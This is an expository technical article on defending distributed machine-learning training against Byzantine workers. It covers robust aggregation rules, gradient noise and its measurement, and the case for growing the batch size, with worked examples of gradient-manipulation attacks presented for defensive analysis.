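# Increasing the Batch Size During Training as a Defence Against Byzantine Workers

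## Distributed training, false gradients and robust aggregation

Byzantine-robust distributed learning studies how to train one model on many computers when some of them may send false results. The usual defence is for a central machine to combine the results using a rule that limits the influence of any small group of senders, instead of taking a plain average. Such rules work best when the honest senders nearly agree, and a simple way to bring them closer is to have each one average over more training examples before it reports. Raising that number as training goes on is therefore a defence in its own right, though it requires extra computation at every step.

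### One training step

A model has d adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector θ. A loss function ℓ(θ; z) measures how wrong the model's output is on a training example z, and training adjusts θ to make the expected loss F(θ) small. The gradient ∇F(θ) is the vector of F's d slopes, one per parameter. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so a short step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Computing the gradient exactly would require every example the data source could produce, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample, the mini-batch.

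In the distributed version one machine, the server, holds the parameters, and n other machines, the workers, compute gradients. Step t goes as follows.

1. The server sends the current parameters θ_t to all the workers.
2. Worker i draws B examples at random, computes the gradient of the loss on each, and sends back their average, g_i = (1/B) Σ_j ∇ℓ(θ_t; z_ij).
3. The server averages the n vectors it receives and updates the model: θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η · (1/n) Σ_i g_i, where η is the learning rate.

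The batch size B is the number of examples each worker uses per step, so n workers use nB examples in total. Papers differ in how they define batch size. *Garfield* (Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software library for this kind of training, uses b for the size of the whole mini-batch, so each worker gets b/n examples.

### Why averaging B examples divides the variance by B

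The gradient on one random example misses the true gradient by some error u_j = ∇ℓ(θ; z_j) − ∇F(θ). These errors average to zero over the data. Let σ² stand for their variance, meaning the expected squared length E‖u_j‖². A worker that averages B examples makes the error (1/B)(u_1 + … + u_B), whose expected squared length is

(1/B²) Σ_j Σ_k E⟨u_j, u_k⟩.

When j and k differ, the expected inner product is zero, because the draws are independent and each error has mean zero. The B terms with j = k each equal σ², so the total is Bσ²/B² = σ²/B, and the standard deviation is σ/√B. With σ = 8, a batch of 16 gives an error of about 2 and a batch of 64 an error of about 1, so halving the noise takes four times as many examples. This reduction depends on the draws being independent, and a worker whose 64 examples are near-copies of one another gains very little from averaging them.

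As early as 2017, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved a guarantee for their robust rule that holds only if the noise is small relative to the gradient. They pointed to mini-batches as a way to meet this condition, at least "to a certain extent".

In two early theoretical papers, *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018), each worker computes its gradient on its entire local data set at every step instead of sampling from it. Honest workers' gradients still differ by chance because each worker holds a different random share of the data, and the batch cannot grow beyond what a worker has stored.

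### Byzantine workers and the usual threat model

A Byzantine worker is one that may send the server anything. Leslie Lamport and colleagues introduced the term in distributed computing in 1982. Besides malice, Guerraoui and colleagues count software bugs, hardware defects, corrupted data and lost messages as causes. The server notices when a machine crashes because it stops responding, but a machine that keeps running and returns wrong numbers is much harder to spot.

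The standard threat model assumes that up to f of the n workers are Byzantine, a fraction α = f/n, and that the server does not know which ones. The Byzantine workers know the rule by which the server combines vectors, see what the honest workers send in the same round, and coordinate. Chen and colleagues also assume that the attackers know all the data in the system and the server's random choices, so averaging a randomly chosen subset of workers gives no protection. Few real attackers would know this much, but a guarantee against such an attacker also covers every weaker one. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, a 2025 paper, still uses essentially the same model.

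The server is honest, and fewer than half of the workers are attackers (f < n/2). The attackers must be a minority because if five workers send 1 and five send 100, the server cannot tell from the numbers alone which five are lying.

Authors disagree on whether the Byzantine set may change between steps. Chen and colleagues allow it to change. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, require a fixed set because their defence, momentum, averages each worker's messages over time and so relies on a worker's past behaviour being informative about its present behaviour.

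### What one false gradient does to an average

Suppose a model has a single parameter and is trained by four workers. Three are honest and send gradients of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, which average to 1.0. To make the server compute −50 instead, the fourth worker multiplies that target by four and subtracts the sum of the other gradients. It sends the result, −200 − 3 = −203, and the average of all four becomes −50. The same method works for any target. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that if the server computes any weighted sum with non-zero weights, a single Byzantine worker can make the result equal any vector it chooses. Reweighting therefore does not help unless the server already knows which workers to give zero weight.

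An obvious repair is to choose the one vector closest to all the others, by the sum of squared distances. This rule tolerates one attacker but fails against two. Suppose five honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two colluders send 55 and 10. The average of all seven numbers is 10. Since the average minimises the sum of squared distances, the server picks 10, ten times the honest average. The colluder that sends 55 won't be chosen, but it moves the overall average to its partner's value.

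### Six robust aggregation rules

A robust aggregation rule replaces the average in the third step of training. Six of them recur throughout the literature.

Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, repairs the failed idea above by ignoring distant vectors. It gives each vector a score, the sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and returns the vector with the lowest score. (The name is that of a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire.)

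The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the n values in each of the d coordinates separately, so the result need not equal any vector that a worker sent. The trimmed mean also goes coordinate by coordinate, but drops a fixed share of the values at each end, normally at least α, and averages the rest. Yin and colleagues analysed both rules for distributed training.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all n vectors. Minimizing the sum of squared distances would instead give the average. In Chen and colleagues' method, the server divides the workers' gradients into groups, averages each group, and takes the geometric median of the group averages.

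Centred clipping, from Karimireddy and colleagues, starts from a reference vector v, usually the server's result from the previous step. It measures each worker's difference from v, shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to length τ, and adds the average of the differences to v:

v + (1/n) Σ_i (g_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖g_i − v‖).

The server can repeat the operation from the new point, though one pass was often enough in their experiments. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) objects that the theory behind this method requires knowing the noise level σ in advance, which is seldom possible.

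Minimum-diameter averaging compares every possible group of n − f vectors, finds the one whose two most distant members are closest together, and averages it. This takes little computation when there are few attackers, but with 25 workers of which 11 may be Byzantine, there are 4,457,400 groups to compare at every step.

The table shows the result of applying each rule to the seven numbers from the failed repair, where the honest average is 1.0. The last column gives the number of workers needed for the published guarantees to hold when f of them are Byzantine.

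| Rule | Result on 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 10, 55 | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10 | tolerates none |
| Krum | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 (a three-way tie) | 2f + 3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.1 | 2f + 1 |
| Trimmed mean, two values off each end | 1.1 | 2f + 1 |
| Geometric median | 1.1 | 2f + 1 |
| Centred clipping, v = 1, τ = 0.5, one pass | 1.14 | 10f |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 1.0 | 2f + 1 |

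All six rules withstand this attack, but it is a crude one. If both attackers had sent 1.2, at the edge of the honest values, minimum-diameter averaging would have returned 1.14 as well. The distance between a rule's output and the honest average is called the aggregation error, and it depends on how widely the honest vectors are spread.

Robust rules can also do harm when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on handwritten digits with 16 honest workers and a batch size of 1, making each class of digit half as common as the one before. Rules based on the median and the geometric median stalled at 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common classes, because gradients from rare digits looked like outliers. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not stall at this level. Karimireddy and colleagues add that median-like rules may be adequate on standard image tasks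 with large batches, where the noise is close to a symmetrical bell curve, which is a reason to use larger batches even without an attacker.

### Identical and heterogeneous data

So far, every honest worker has drawn its examples from the same distribution, so their true gradients are equal and their messages differ only by chance. Averaging over enough examples makes these differences arbitrarily small.

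With heterogeneous data, each worker i has its own distribution and hence its own expected loss F_i. A children's hospital and a geriatric clinic would send different gradients even if each averaged over an unlimited supply of patients. Theoretical work usually assumes a constant K that bounds how far apart the honest workers' true gradients can be, with K = 0 corresponding to identical distributions. Increasing the batch size does not reduce K. *ProDiGy* (2025), which proposes a rule for heterogeneous data, reports that existing defences do well when workers' data are similar but degrade significantly when they are not, especially against attackers who collude.

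### Where the workers are not trusted

In federated learning, the standard case, the data stay on the owners' devices, which send only gradients or model updates to the server. *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (Liu, Bastianello and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples: Google's predictive phone keyboard and diagnostic models shared between medical institutions. It also describes peer-to-peer systems, which have no server, so each machine must combine its neighbours' messages itself.

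The theory is hard to apply to hospitals. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) points out that the usual tests simulate 20 to 100 participants, while a medical collaboration may have only a handful. Krum needs five workers to tolerate a single Byzantine one, so it offers no guarantee to a group of four hospitals. If the server weights hospitals by the size of their data sets, robustness depends on the attackers' share of the data, and one large hospital may hold most of the data by itself.

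The other main case is volunteer computing, which *Go With The Flow* (2025) defines as the use of spare computing resources from independent participants around the world. In *Agora* (2026), Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues trained a language model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards on home internet connections. The participants exchange model parameters instead of gradients, and the organisers' machines combine them by a weighted average. A weighted average is a linear rule, so much of the protection has to come from checking each participant's software at admission.

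*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model with participation open to anyone with sufficient hardware. Each participant trains locally for 30 steps and submits the overall change to the model's weights. A validator measures the loss before and after applying a sample of the submissions, and uses the scores to help select which ones enter the average. The system also rescales submissions relative to their median length so that none can dominate the average through size alone. Rescaling doesn't correct a submission's direction, so the validator still has to catch submissions of ordinary length that point the wrong way.

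Open entry also makes it harder to assume an honest majority, since one person can register many workers. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification, which is hard to reconcile with letting anyone join.

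## Why the true gradient shrinks near a minimum and the noise may not

The guarantee that Blanchard and colleagues proved for Krum holds only while the noise in honest gradients is small relative to the true gradient. A batch that meets this condition early in training may fail it later, because the true gradient tends to shrink as the model nears a minimum and the noise need not. The quantity to watch is the noise-to-gradient ratio, the standard deviation of an honest worker's gradient divided by the norm (the length) of the true gradient:

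ratio = σ / (√B · ‖∇F(θ)‖).

The case for growing the batch, rather than using a large one from the start, depends on this ratio rising during training. For simple losses, a rising ratio follows from a few lines of algebra, but for neural networks it is an empirical question and the evidence is mixed.

### How smoothness forces the gradient down

Optimisation theory usually assumes that the loss is L-smooth, which means that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved:

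‖∇F(θ) − ∇F(θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖.

Let θ* be a minimum. The gradient is zero there, so setting θ′ = θ* gives

‖∇F(θ)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ*‖.

With L = 10, a model within 0.01 of the minimum has a gradient no longer than 0.1.

A second bound uses the loss instead of the distance. Smoothness limits how far the loss after a gradient step can depart from a straight-line prediction:

F(θ − η∇F(θ)) ≤ F(θ) − η‖∇F(θ)‖² + (Lη²/2)‖∇F(θ)‖².

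With η = 1/L the right-hand side becomes F(θ) − ‖∇F(θ)‖²/(2L). The left-hand side cannot be lower than F*, the lowest value the loss can take, so

‖∇F(θ)‖² ≤ 2L(F(θ) − F*).

In other words, if the gradient were any longer, a single step would take the loss below its own minimum.

How fast the gradient shrinks depends on the shape of the loss. A strongly convex loss is a bowl that curves upward by at least some μ > 0 in every direction, and for such a loss the reverse inequality ‖∇F(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(θ) − F*) also holds. Putting this into the step inequality shows that each step with η = 1/L multiplies the excess loss F − F* by at most 1 − μ/L. The decay is therefore geometric:

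‖∇F(θ_t)‖² ≤ 2L(1 − μ/L)^t (F(θ_0) − F*).

If μ/L = 0.01, the bound on the gradient norm falls tenfold about every 458 steps.

The guarantee is much weaker for neural networks, because their losses are non-convex. Each step still lowers the loss by at least ‖∇F(θ_t)‖²/(2L), and the total decrease cannot exceed F(θ_0) − F*, so the average squared gradient norm over T steps is at most 2L(F(θ_0) − F*)/T. Making this bound on the norm ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps. The bound also applies only to the average over the run, so the gradient at the last step may still be large.

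### Why the noise can persist

At a minimum of the loss, the gradients of the individual examples average to zero, but each of them can still be far from zero. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and the loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)². The gradient on that example is θ − z, and the true gradient is θ minus the mean of the data, so the minimum is at the mean. There, examples above the mean still pull θ up and examples below it pull θ down, and the pulls cancel. The error of a single example's gradient is the difference between z and the mean, so σ² equals the variance of the data for every θ. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) uses a version with many parameters as a toy model of a neural network.

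"An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" popularised the gradient noise scale, which in its simplest form is σ²/‖∇F(θ)‖². The noise-to-gradient ratio at batch size B is √(noise scale / B), so it equals 1 when B equals the noise scale.

If σ = 20 and each worker averages B = 100 examples, the noise in each worker's gradient is 20/√100 = 2 throughout training.

| True gradient | Noise | Noise-to-gradient ratio | Gradient noise scale |
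|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 20 | 40,000 |

If the noise is normally distributed, a worker in the first row reports a gradient with the wrong sign about three times in ten million, while a worker in the last row does so 48% of the time. Returning the ratio to 0.2 in the last row would take a batch of one million.

### The error floor of constant-step SGD

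The last row assumes that training gets that close to the minimum. With a fixed learning rate and batch size, it may not. Consider a single honest worker. Its noise adds σ²/B to the expected squared length of the gradient it sends, so the step inequality becomes

E F(θ_{t+1}) ≤ F(θ_t) − η‖∇F(θ_t)‖² + (Lη²/2)(‖∇F(θ_t)‖² + σ²/B).

The useful term, η‖∇F‖², shrinks with the gradient, but the noise term stays put, and progress stops when the two balance. Summing over T steps and rearranging gives, for η < 2/L, a bound on the average expected squared gradient:

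2(F(θ_0) − F*) / (η(2 − Lη)T) + Lησ² / ((2 − Lη)B).

*Adaptive Batch Size and Learning Rate Scheduler for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Umeda and Iiduka, 2025) uses a bound of this form. More steps remove the first term and leave the second, which is the error floor. For small η, the floor is close to Lησ²/(2B), so halving the learning rate or doubling the batch size roughly halves it. When a server averages gradients from n honest workers, the floor is lower by a further factor of about n.

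An upper bound does not prove that training really stalls, but the one-parameter example has an exact solution. Let v be the expected squared distance from the minimum. A step multiplies the distance by 1 − η and adds noise with variance η²σ²/B, so v settles where

v = (1 − η)²v + η²σ²/B, which gives v = ησ² / ((2 − η)B).

Here L = 1 and the gradient equals the distance, so this equals the floor in the general bound. With η = 0.1, σ = 20 and B = 100, the typical gradient settles at about 0.46, and the gradient never stays as low as 0.1 for long.

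Cutting the learning rate to 0.005 brings the size of the true gradient to 0.1 but leaves the noise at 2, so the ratio of noise to gradient, which matters for robustness, ends at 20. Raising the batch size to about 2,100 with η still at 0.1 also brings the gradient to 0.1, but it lowers the noise to 0.44, so the ratio ends at 4.4.

Dividing the noise variance by v and taking the square root gives a final ratio of √((2 − η)/η), which depends on the learning rate but not on the batch size. With a larger fixed batch, the model settles closer to the minimum, where the true gradient has shrunk as much as the noise has. At any given distance from the minimum, the larger batch still gives a lower ratio, but this advantage disappears once the run has settled.

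*Accelerating SGDM via Learning Rate and Batch Size Schedules* (Kondo and Iiduka, 2025) derives a bound for SGD with momentum. At a constant batch size B, the bound has a floor of σ²/B, even if the learning rate decays. Kondo and Iiduka attribute this floor to their method of proof rather than to momentum itself.

### Noise scales measured in 2018

To predict the largest batch worth using, McCandlish and colleagues approximated the loss by a quadratic. They found that the best step with batch size B achieves a fraction 1/(1 + noise scale/B) of the progress of a noiseless step. A batch equal to the noise scale thus gets half the possible progress, and much larger batches mostly waste computation. The noise scale in this result weights each direction by the curvature of the loss. It equals the simple σ²/‖∇F‖² if the loss curves equally in all directions, which McCandlish and colleagues call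 unrealistic.

The simple version can be measured with two batch sizes, because the expected squared norm of a mini-batch gradient is ‖∇F‖² + σ²/B, which gives two equations in two unknowns. In the first row of the worked example, batches of 1 and 100 have expected squared norms of 500 and 104, so σ² = 396/0.99 = 400 and ‖∇F‖² = 100. In the last row the norms are 400.01 and 4.01, and the true gradient contributes only 0.01 to each, so the estimate has to average over many batches. Distributed training already provides both batch sizes, since the server can compare individual workers' gradients with their average, but if some workers are Byzantine, neither measurement is trustworthy. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the gradients of the normalisation layers alone are enough to track the noise scale, according to *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are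 Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024).

The table gives some of McCandlish and colleagues' measurements.

| Task | Early in training | Average over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 50 images | 900 images |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 400 images | 2,000 images |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 4,000 images | 30,000 images |
| Language modelling (Billion Word) | 1,000 tokens | 150,000 tokens |
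| Autoencoder, house numbers | 2 images | 2 images |
| Variational autoencoder, house numbers | 10 images | 10 images |

On ImageNet, the noise scale rose from 2,000 to 100,000 during the main phase of training, and into the millions near the end. For a worker that averages 256 images, the rise to 100,000 increases the noise-to-gradient ratio from 2.8 to about 20. The two autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct images, show no such rise.

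Some of the growth in the noise scale comes from lowering the learning rate, which the ImageNet run cut tenfold three times. In the toy model, the noise scale at the floor is proportional to B/η. McCandlish and colleagues tested this on a house-number classifier and a language model. Partway through training, they lowered η, raised B, or did both, so that η/B fell by a factor of 16. The noise scale rose by a factor of 16 and returned to roughly its old value once they restored the settings. Growth in the noise scale can therefore reflect the training schedule as much as the data, and there should be less of it if the learning rate is never lowered.

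### Models that fit every example

The noise persists in the one-parameter example because no value of θ suits all the data. A large network can often fit its whole training set, and then the noise disappears as well. To see why, apply the second smoothness bound to one example at a time. If every example's loss is L-smooth and never negative, then ‖∇ℓ(θ; z)‖² ≤ 2Lℓ(θ; z), and averaging over examples gives

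σ² ≤ 2L·F(θ).

As the training loss goes to zero, so does the gradient variance σ². If the loss is also strongly convex, then ‖∇F(θ)‖² ≥ 2μF(θ), and the noise scale σ²/‖∇F(θ)‖² never exceeds L/μ. With the noise scale bounded, the argument for increasing the batch size indefinitely fails.

On small image datasets, the noise can nearly vanish along with the true gradient. Defazio (2025) notes in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* that mini-batch gradient norms on MNIST and CIFAR-10 often end near zero. Those norms include the noise, so it must be close to zero as well. These two datasets were long the standard tests of optimisation methods, and Karimireddy and colleagues also used handwritten digits to test robust rules.

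However, the ratio of noise to gradient can rise while the noise vanishes. Suppose that only a fraction p of examples still have a non-zero gradient, because the model already fits the rest. The true gradient is then p times the average gradient of those examples, so the noise scale is at least 1/p − 1. If one example in a thousand still has a non-zero gradient, the noise scale is at least 999, however small the gradients are. This would explain how the noise scale on CIFAR-10 could grow in the 2018 measurements even though such networks eventually fit their training data.

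*Which Negatives Matter?* (2026) reports an extreme case in training a model to match images to long captions. With the standard loss, the median norm of a mini-batch gradient was exactly zero in five of the ten epochs (passes through the data), so at least half of the sampled batches in those epochs had zero gradient. Two honest workers that both drew such batches would send identical gradients, but if only one did, their gradients would differ by the other worker's entire gradient.

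### Gradients that stay flat on ImageNet

On larger datasets the gradient may not shrink at all. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained a 101-layer image classifier on ImageNet for 90 epochs, with the usual tenfold cut in the learning rate every 30 epochs. The training loss levelled off at each learning rate, while the gradient norm stayed roughly unchanged and the noise increased. The gradient also failed to reach zero in Transformer-XL, a language model. On CIFAR-10, however, it went to zero.

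Sampling error does not explain the result. A small sample overstates the gradient norm because it adds noise. In their ImageNet test, the estimate fell from 2.68 with the smallest sample to 0.70 with the largest, by which point it had levelled off. They used about 160,000 images for each measurement. Longer training did not help, as a run of 300 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.01 made no clear progress after about epoch 50.

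Zhang and colleagues illustrate one possible cause with the function 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, for which L = 100. With η = 0.01, noiseless gradient descent converges to a minimum. With η = 0.04, above the stability limit of 2/L = 0.02, it jumps between a few points forever, and the average gradient stays large. A network trained at a learning rate too high for its curvature could behave similarly.

They also found that smaller learning rates led to larger gradients and more noise, the opposite of what the floor formula predicts if L and σ are constant. In these networks, L and σ both change with the learning rate, so the formula poorly predicts how far the gradient will fall.

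In the ImageNet result, the noise grows while the gradient stays about the same size, so the ratio of noise to gradient still rises. A fixed batch therefore becomes less adequate for robust aggregation as training goes on, even though the usual explanation, that the gradient shrinks, is wrong for this network.

### Language models

Large language models usually train on each piece of text only once, and the preceding words rarely determine the next word. Because the models cannot fit every example, there is little reason to expect the noise to vanish. It is harder to tell whether the true gradient shrinks, partly because engineers log the norm of a mini-batch gradient. Defazio points out that in single-pass training this norm mostly reflects noise and the scale of the normalisation layers.

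It can even go up. In Defazio's run of a 120-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end. The cause is an interaction between the learning-rate schedule and weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Write λ for the strength of the decay. A normalisation layer rescales its input, so multiplying the preceding weights by a constant does not change the output, and the gradient g is perpendicular to those weights. By Pythagoras, one SGD step changes the squared length of the weights to

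(1 − ηλ)²‖θ‖² + η²‖g‖².

The length of θ stays constant when decay and growth cancel, which for small ηλ happens at ‖g‖/‖θ‖ = √(2λ/η). Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100 therefore raises the equilibrium ratio tenfold, although the ratio in real runs lags behind. Defazio gives a rougher argument for Adam, the optimiser family normally used for language models. Making the weight decay proportional to the learning rate removed most of the rise.

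This is weak evidence against the premise of growing batches. If the weights before a normalisation layer halve in length, every example's gradient with respect to them doubles. The true gradient and the noise both double, so the noise-to-gradient ratio stays the same.

More direct evidence comes from measurements of the critical batch size, the largest batch that does not slow learning per token. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it at many points in the training of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. From each checkpoint they trained several copies for 2 billion tokens each, using different batch sizes and scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. They defined the critical batch size as the largest whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss from smaller batches. It started near zero, rose quickly, and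 levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) repeats this finding and treats the simple noise scale as a useful intuition, not an exact estimator.

Runs on more data also have larger critical batches. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a law fitted in earlier work, in which the critical batch is 22.91·D^0.47 tokens for a run of D tokens. That is about 390,000 tokens for a run of one billion tokens and 4.1 million for a run of 152 billion. The law compares whole runs of different lengths, so it can't show how the critical batch behaves late in a single run.

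The critical batch size is a different quantity from the noise scale. When Merrill and colleagues measured both, the noise scale was several orders of magnitude smaller, and for the 7-billion-parameter model the two followed different trends over training. They suggest this is because the theory linking the two assumes plain SGD, while language models use Adam, and also assumes equal curvature in all directions.

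Of the two, the noise scale is the one that matters to a defender, because robust rules respond to how far apart honest gradients are. Its low value here helps the defender. Even two orders of magnitude below 4,096 documents, it would be only about 41, so a worker with a fairly modest batch could already send more signal than noise. These measurements don't show how much the ratio worsens over a run, or whether it worsens at all.

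Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, go further and treat the noise scale as constant. They model the expected squared norm of a mini-batch gradient as G² + X/B, with G and X fixed for the whole run, and use this to predict the loss from the learning rates and batch sizes. For a model with about a billion parameters, the predictions fit the loss curves closely after an initial phase. This is only indirect evidence against a noise-to-gradient ratio that rises without limit, because they fitted the constants to losses rather than gradients. Also, G is an upper bound on the true gradient in their theory, so the true gradient could still shrink while G stays fixed.

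### Which settings fit the premise

This applies most clearly to a convex model trained on data that it cannot fit exactly, such as regularised linear or logistic regression with noisy labels. The true gradient is zero at the minimum, but the gradients of individual examples still differ there. Unless the learning rate falls or the batch grows, the run stops making progress before it reaches the minimum, and the ratio of noise to true gradient stops rising.

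Image classifiers mostly follow this pattern too. The measured noise scales grew on all three image-classification datasets in the table, though on ImageNet a growing batch may have to offset rising noise rather than a vanishing gradient. The autoencoders do not follow the pattern, and neither do strongly convex models that can fit every example. For language models, the evidence for persistent noise is much stronger than the evidence for a steadily rising ratio of noise to gradient. Anyone planning to grow the batch for robustness would do well to measure the noise scale first, in a trial run on trusted machines.

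## How gradient noise gives an attacker room

Robust aggregation rules remove or weaken vectors that are far from the rest. A false vector therefore keeps its influence if it is no further out than the honest ones, and it can be further out when the honest gradients are noisier. Recent theory expresses this as a bound on the aggregation error, while older theory sets a limit on the noise-to-gradient ratio. Either one can be used to derive a minimum batch size.

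### The aggregation error bound

Karimireddy and colleagues define a good rule as follows. Let ρ² bound the expected squared distance between any two honest vectors, so that E‖g_i − g_j‖² ≤ ρ², and let ḡ be the average of the honest vectors. A rule with output R is robust if, up to some maximum share of Byzantine workers,

E‖R − ḡ‖² ≤ cαρ²,

where c is a constant that depends on the rule. The bound is zero when there are no Byzantine workers. It is also zero when all honest vectors are identical, because the server can then simply take the vector that most workers sent.

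For identically distributed data, the batch size determines ρ². Write e_i = g_i − ∇F(θ) for the error in worker i's gradient. The true gradient cancels in the difference between two honest vectors, so

E‖g_i − g_j‖² = E‖e_i − e_j‖² = E‖e_i‖² + E‖e_j‖² − 2E⟨e_i, e_j⟩.

The first two terms are at most σ²/B each, and the last is zero because the workers sample independently. Hence ρ² ≤ 2σ²/B, and

E‖R − ḡ‖² ≤ 2cασ²/B.

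Doubling the batch halves this bound. Taking the square root and dividing by ‖∇F(θ)‖ shows that the typical error, as a fraction of the true gradient, is at most √(2cα) times the noise-to-gradient ratio.

How useful this is depends on c. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that centred clipping meets the definition with c = 4000 for α up to 0.1. At α = 0.1 that allows an error 28 times as large as the noise in one worker's gradient, which is too loose to be useful in practice, though they say they did not try to optimise the constants. Their proof gives a much smaller bound when clipping starts from a point that is independent of the vectors and already within about ρ of the true mean. The expected squared error after one pass is then at most 30αρ², which at α = 0.1 corresponds to an error of about 2.4 times the noise.

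The median and Krum don't meet the definition, because they can differ from the honest average even when nobody attacks. For example, if an odd number of workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability, the mean is 0, but the median is always +1 or −1, however many workers there are. A larger batch mostly fixes this. If each worker averages 100 such draws before reporting, its value has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the median is close to 0.

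### Why no rule can remove the error

Karimireddy and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, αρ², for every possible rule. The proof compares two situations that look the same to the server.

Suppose that there are 16 workers, up to a quarter of them may be Byzantine, and ρ = 1. The server receives fourteen 0s and two 2s. One explanation is that everybody is honest and an honest worker sends 2 with probability 1/8, in which case the right answer is the mean, 0.25. The other is that honest workers always send 0 and two Byzantine workers sent the 2s, in which case the right answer is 0. Nothing in the numbers favours either explanation, so whatever the server returns will be wrong in at least one of them. For general α and ρ, the rare value is ρ/√α, an honest worker sends it with probability α/2, and the two right answers differ by ρ√α/2. The squared gap is αρ²/4. (The theorem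 itself says αρ², but the proof yields only this smaller figure, and the difference is a constant factor.)

A rare value might be an honest gradient from an unusual class of image, such as the rare digits that median-based rules ignored. If the server keeps such values, attackers can imitate them.

Adding workers does not narrow the gap, which is the same for 16 workers as for 16,000 with the same Byzantine share. For a given α, the only way to narrow it is to reduce ρ, which a larger batch does.

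The bound describes the worst kind of noise, with rare but very large errors. If honest vectors were always within ρ of a known centre, centred clipping from that point with radius ρ would leave them unchanged. Byzantine workers could then shift the result by only about αρ. The squared error would be about α²ρ², which at α = 0.1 is a tenth of αρ². Averages over many examples tend to have fewer extreme values than single examples, so a larger batch may reduce the attacker's influence by more than the factor 1/B suggests.

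A similar argument applies to a whole training run. Karimireddy and colleagues consider any method whose result doesn't change when the workers' vectors are shuffled within a round, which includes all six rules described earlier. For every such method there is a strongly convex problem on which, given enough workers, the expected excess loss never falls below a constant times ασ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of the vectors the workers send. If each worker averages the gradients of B examples, and σ² is instead the variance of a single example's gradient, this bound becomes a constant times ασ²/(μB).

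The proof again uses a pair of problems. In the first, all workers are honest, but at each step a few random workers report a gradient with a large extra pull in one direction. These pulls are genuine and move the minimum. In the second, honest gradients are exact and the minimum is at zero, but Byzantine workers imitate the pulls. Because these imitated pulls always come from the same workers, a server that tracked each worker over time could tell the two problems apart. Momentum uses this difference. Without such tracking, a fixed batch size leaves a permanent error, while a growing batch size keeps lowering the error floor.

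### When the error outgrows the gradient

Early in training, the aggregation error does little harm. In the running example, σ = 20 and B = 100, so the noise in each worker's gradient is 2. If one worker in eight is Byzantine, the two right answers in the construction above differ by 0.5. Suppose the attackers push the server's result by this amount against the true gradient at every step.

If the attacker shifts the server's gradient estimate by −0.5, a true gradient of 10 becomes 9.5, and training continues almost as before. A true gradient of 1 becomes 0.5, so progress is half as fast. A true gradient of 0.1 becomes −0.4, which moves the model away from the minimum. The model stops where the true gradient is 0.5, because the shift cancels it exactly.

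With many parameters, let e = R − ∇F(θ) be the error in the server's result. A short step along −R lowers the loss if R and the true gradient have a positive inner product, and

⟨R, ∇F(θ)⟩ = ‖∇F(θ)‖² + ⟨e, ∇F(θ)⟩ ≥ ‖∇F(θ)‖ · (‖∇F(θ)‖ − ‖e‖).

The step is therefore sure to go downhill as long as the error is shorter than the gradient. If the error is longer, an attacker who controls its direction can make the step go uphill.

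Some optimisers need a smaller error to guarantee progress. Muon, a method for training neural networks, takes steps whose length does not depend on the size of the gradient. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) shows that each step of length η lowers the loss by at least η times the gradient norm, minus 2η times the error, minus Lη²/2. This bound no longer guarantees progress once the error reaches half the gradient norm, however small the learning rate.

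### Two attacks that stay within the spread

Early attacks on distributed training used vectors far from the honest ones, and defences were designed to detect them. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) introduced an attack that instead changes many parameters slightly. The colluding workers compute honest results on their own data to estimate the mean and standard deviation of every coordinate. They all send the same vector, equal to the mean plus z standard deviations in each coordinate. If the data are identically distributed, the colluders' own results are a fair sample of everyone's, so they do not need to see what the honest workers send.

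To control a median, the colluders need enough honest workers whose values are further from the mean than theirs, in the same direction. With 24 colluders among 50 workers, two such honest workers are enough. Baruch and colleagues calculate that z, the colluders' distance from the mean in standard deviations, can then be as large as 1.75, but their formula counts all 50 workers. Counting only the 26 honest ones gives about 1.4.

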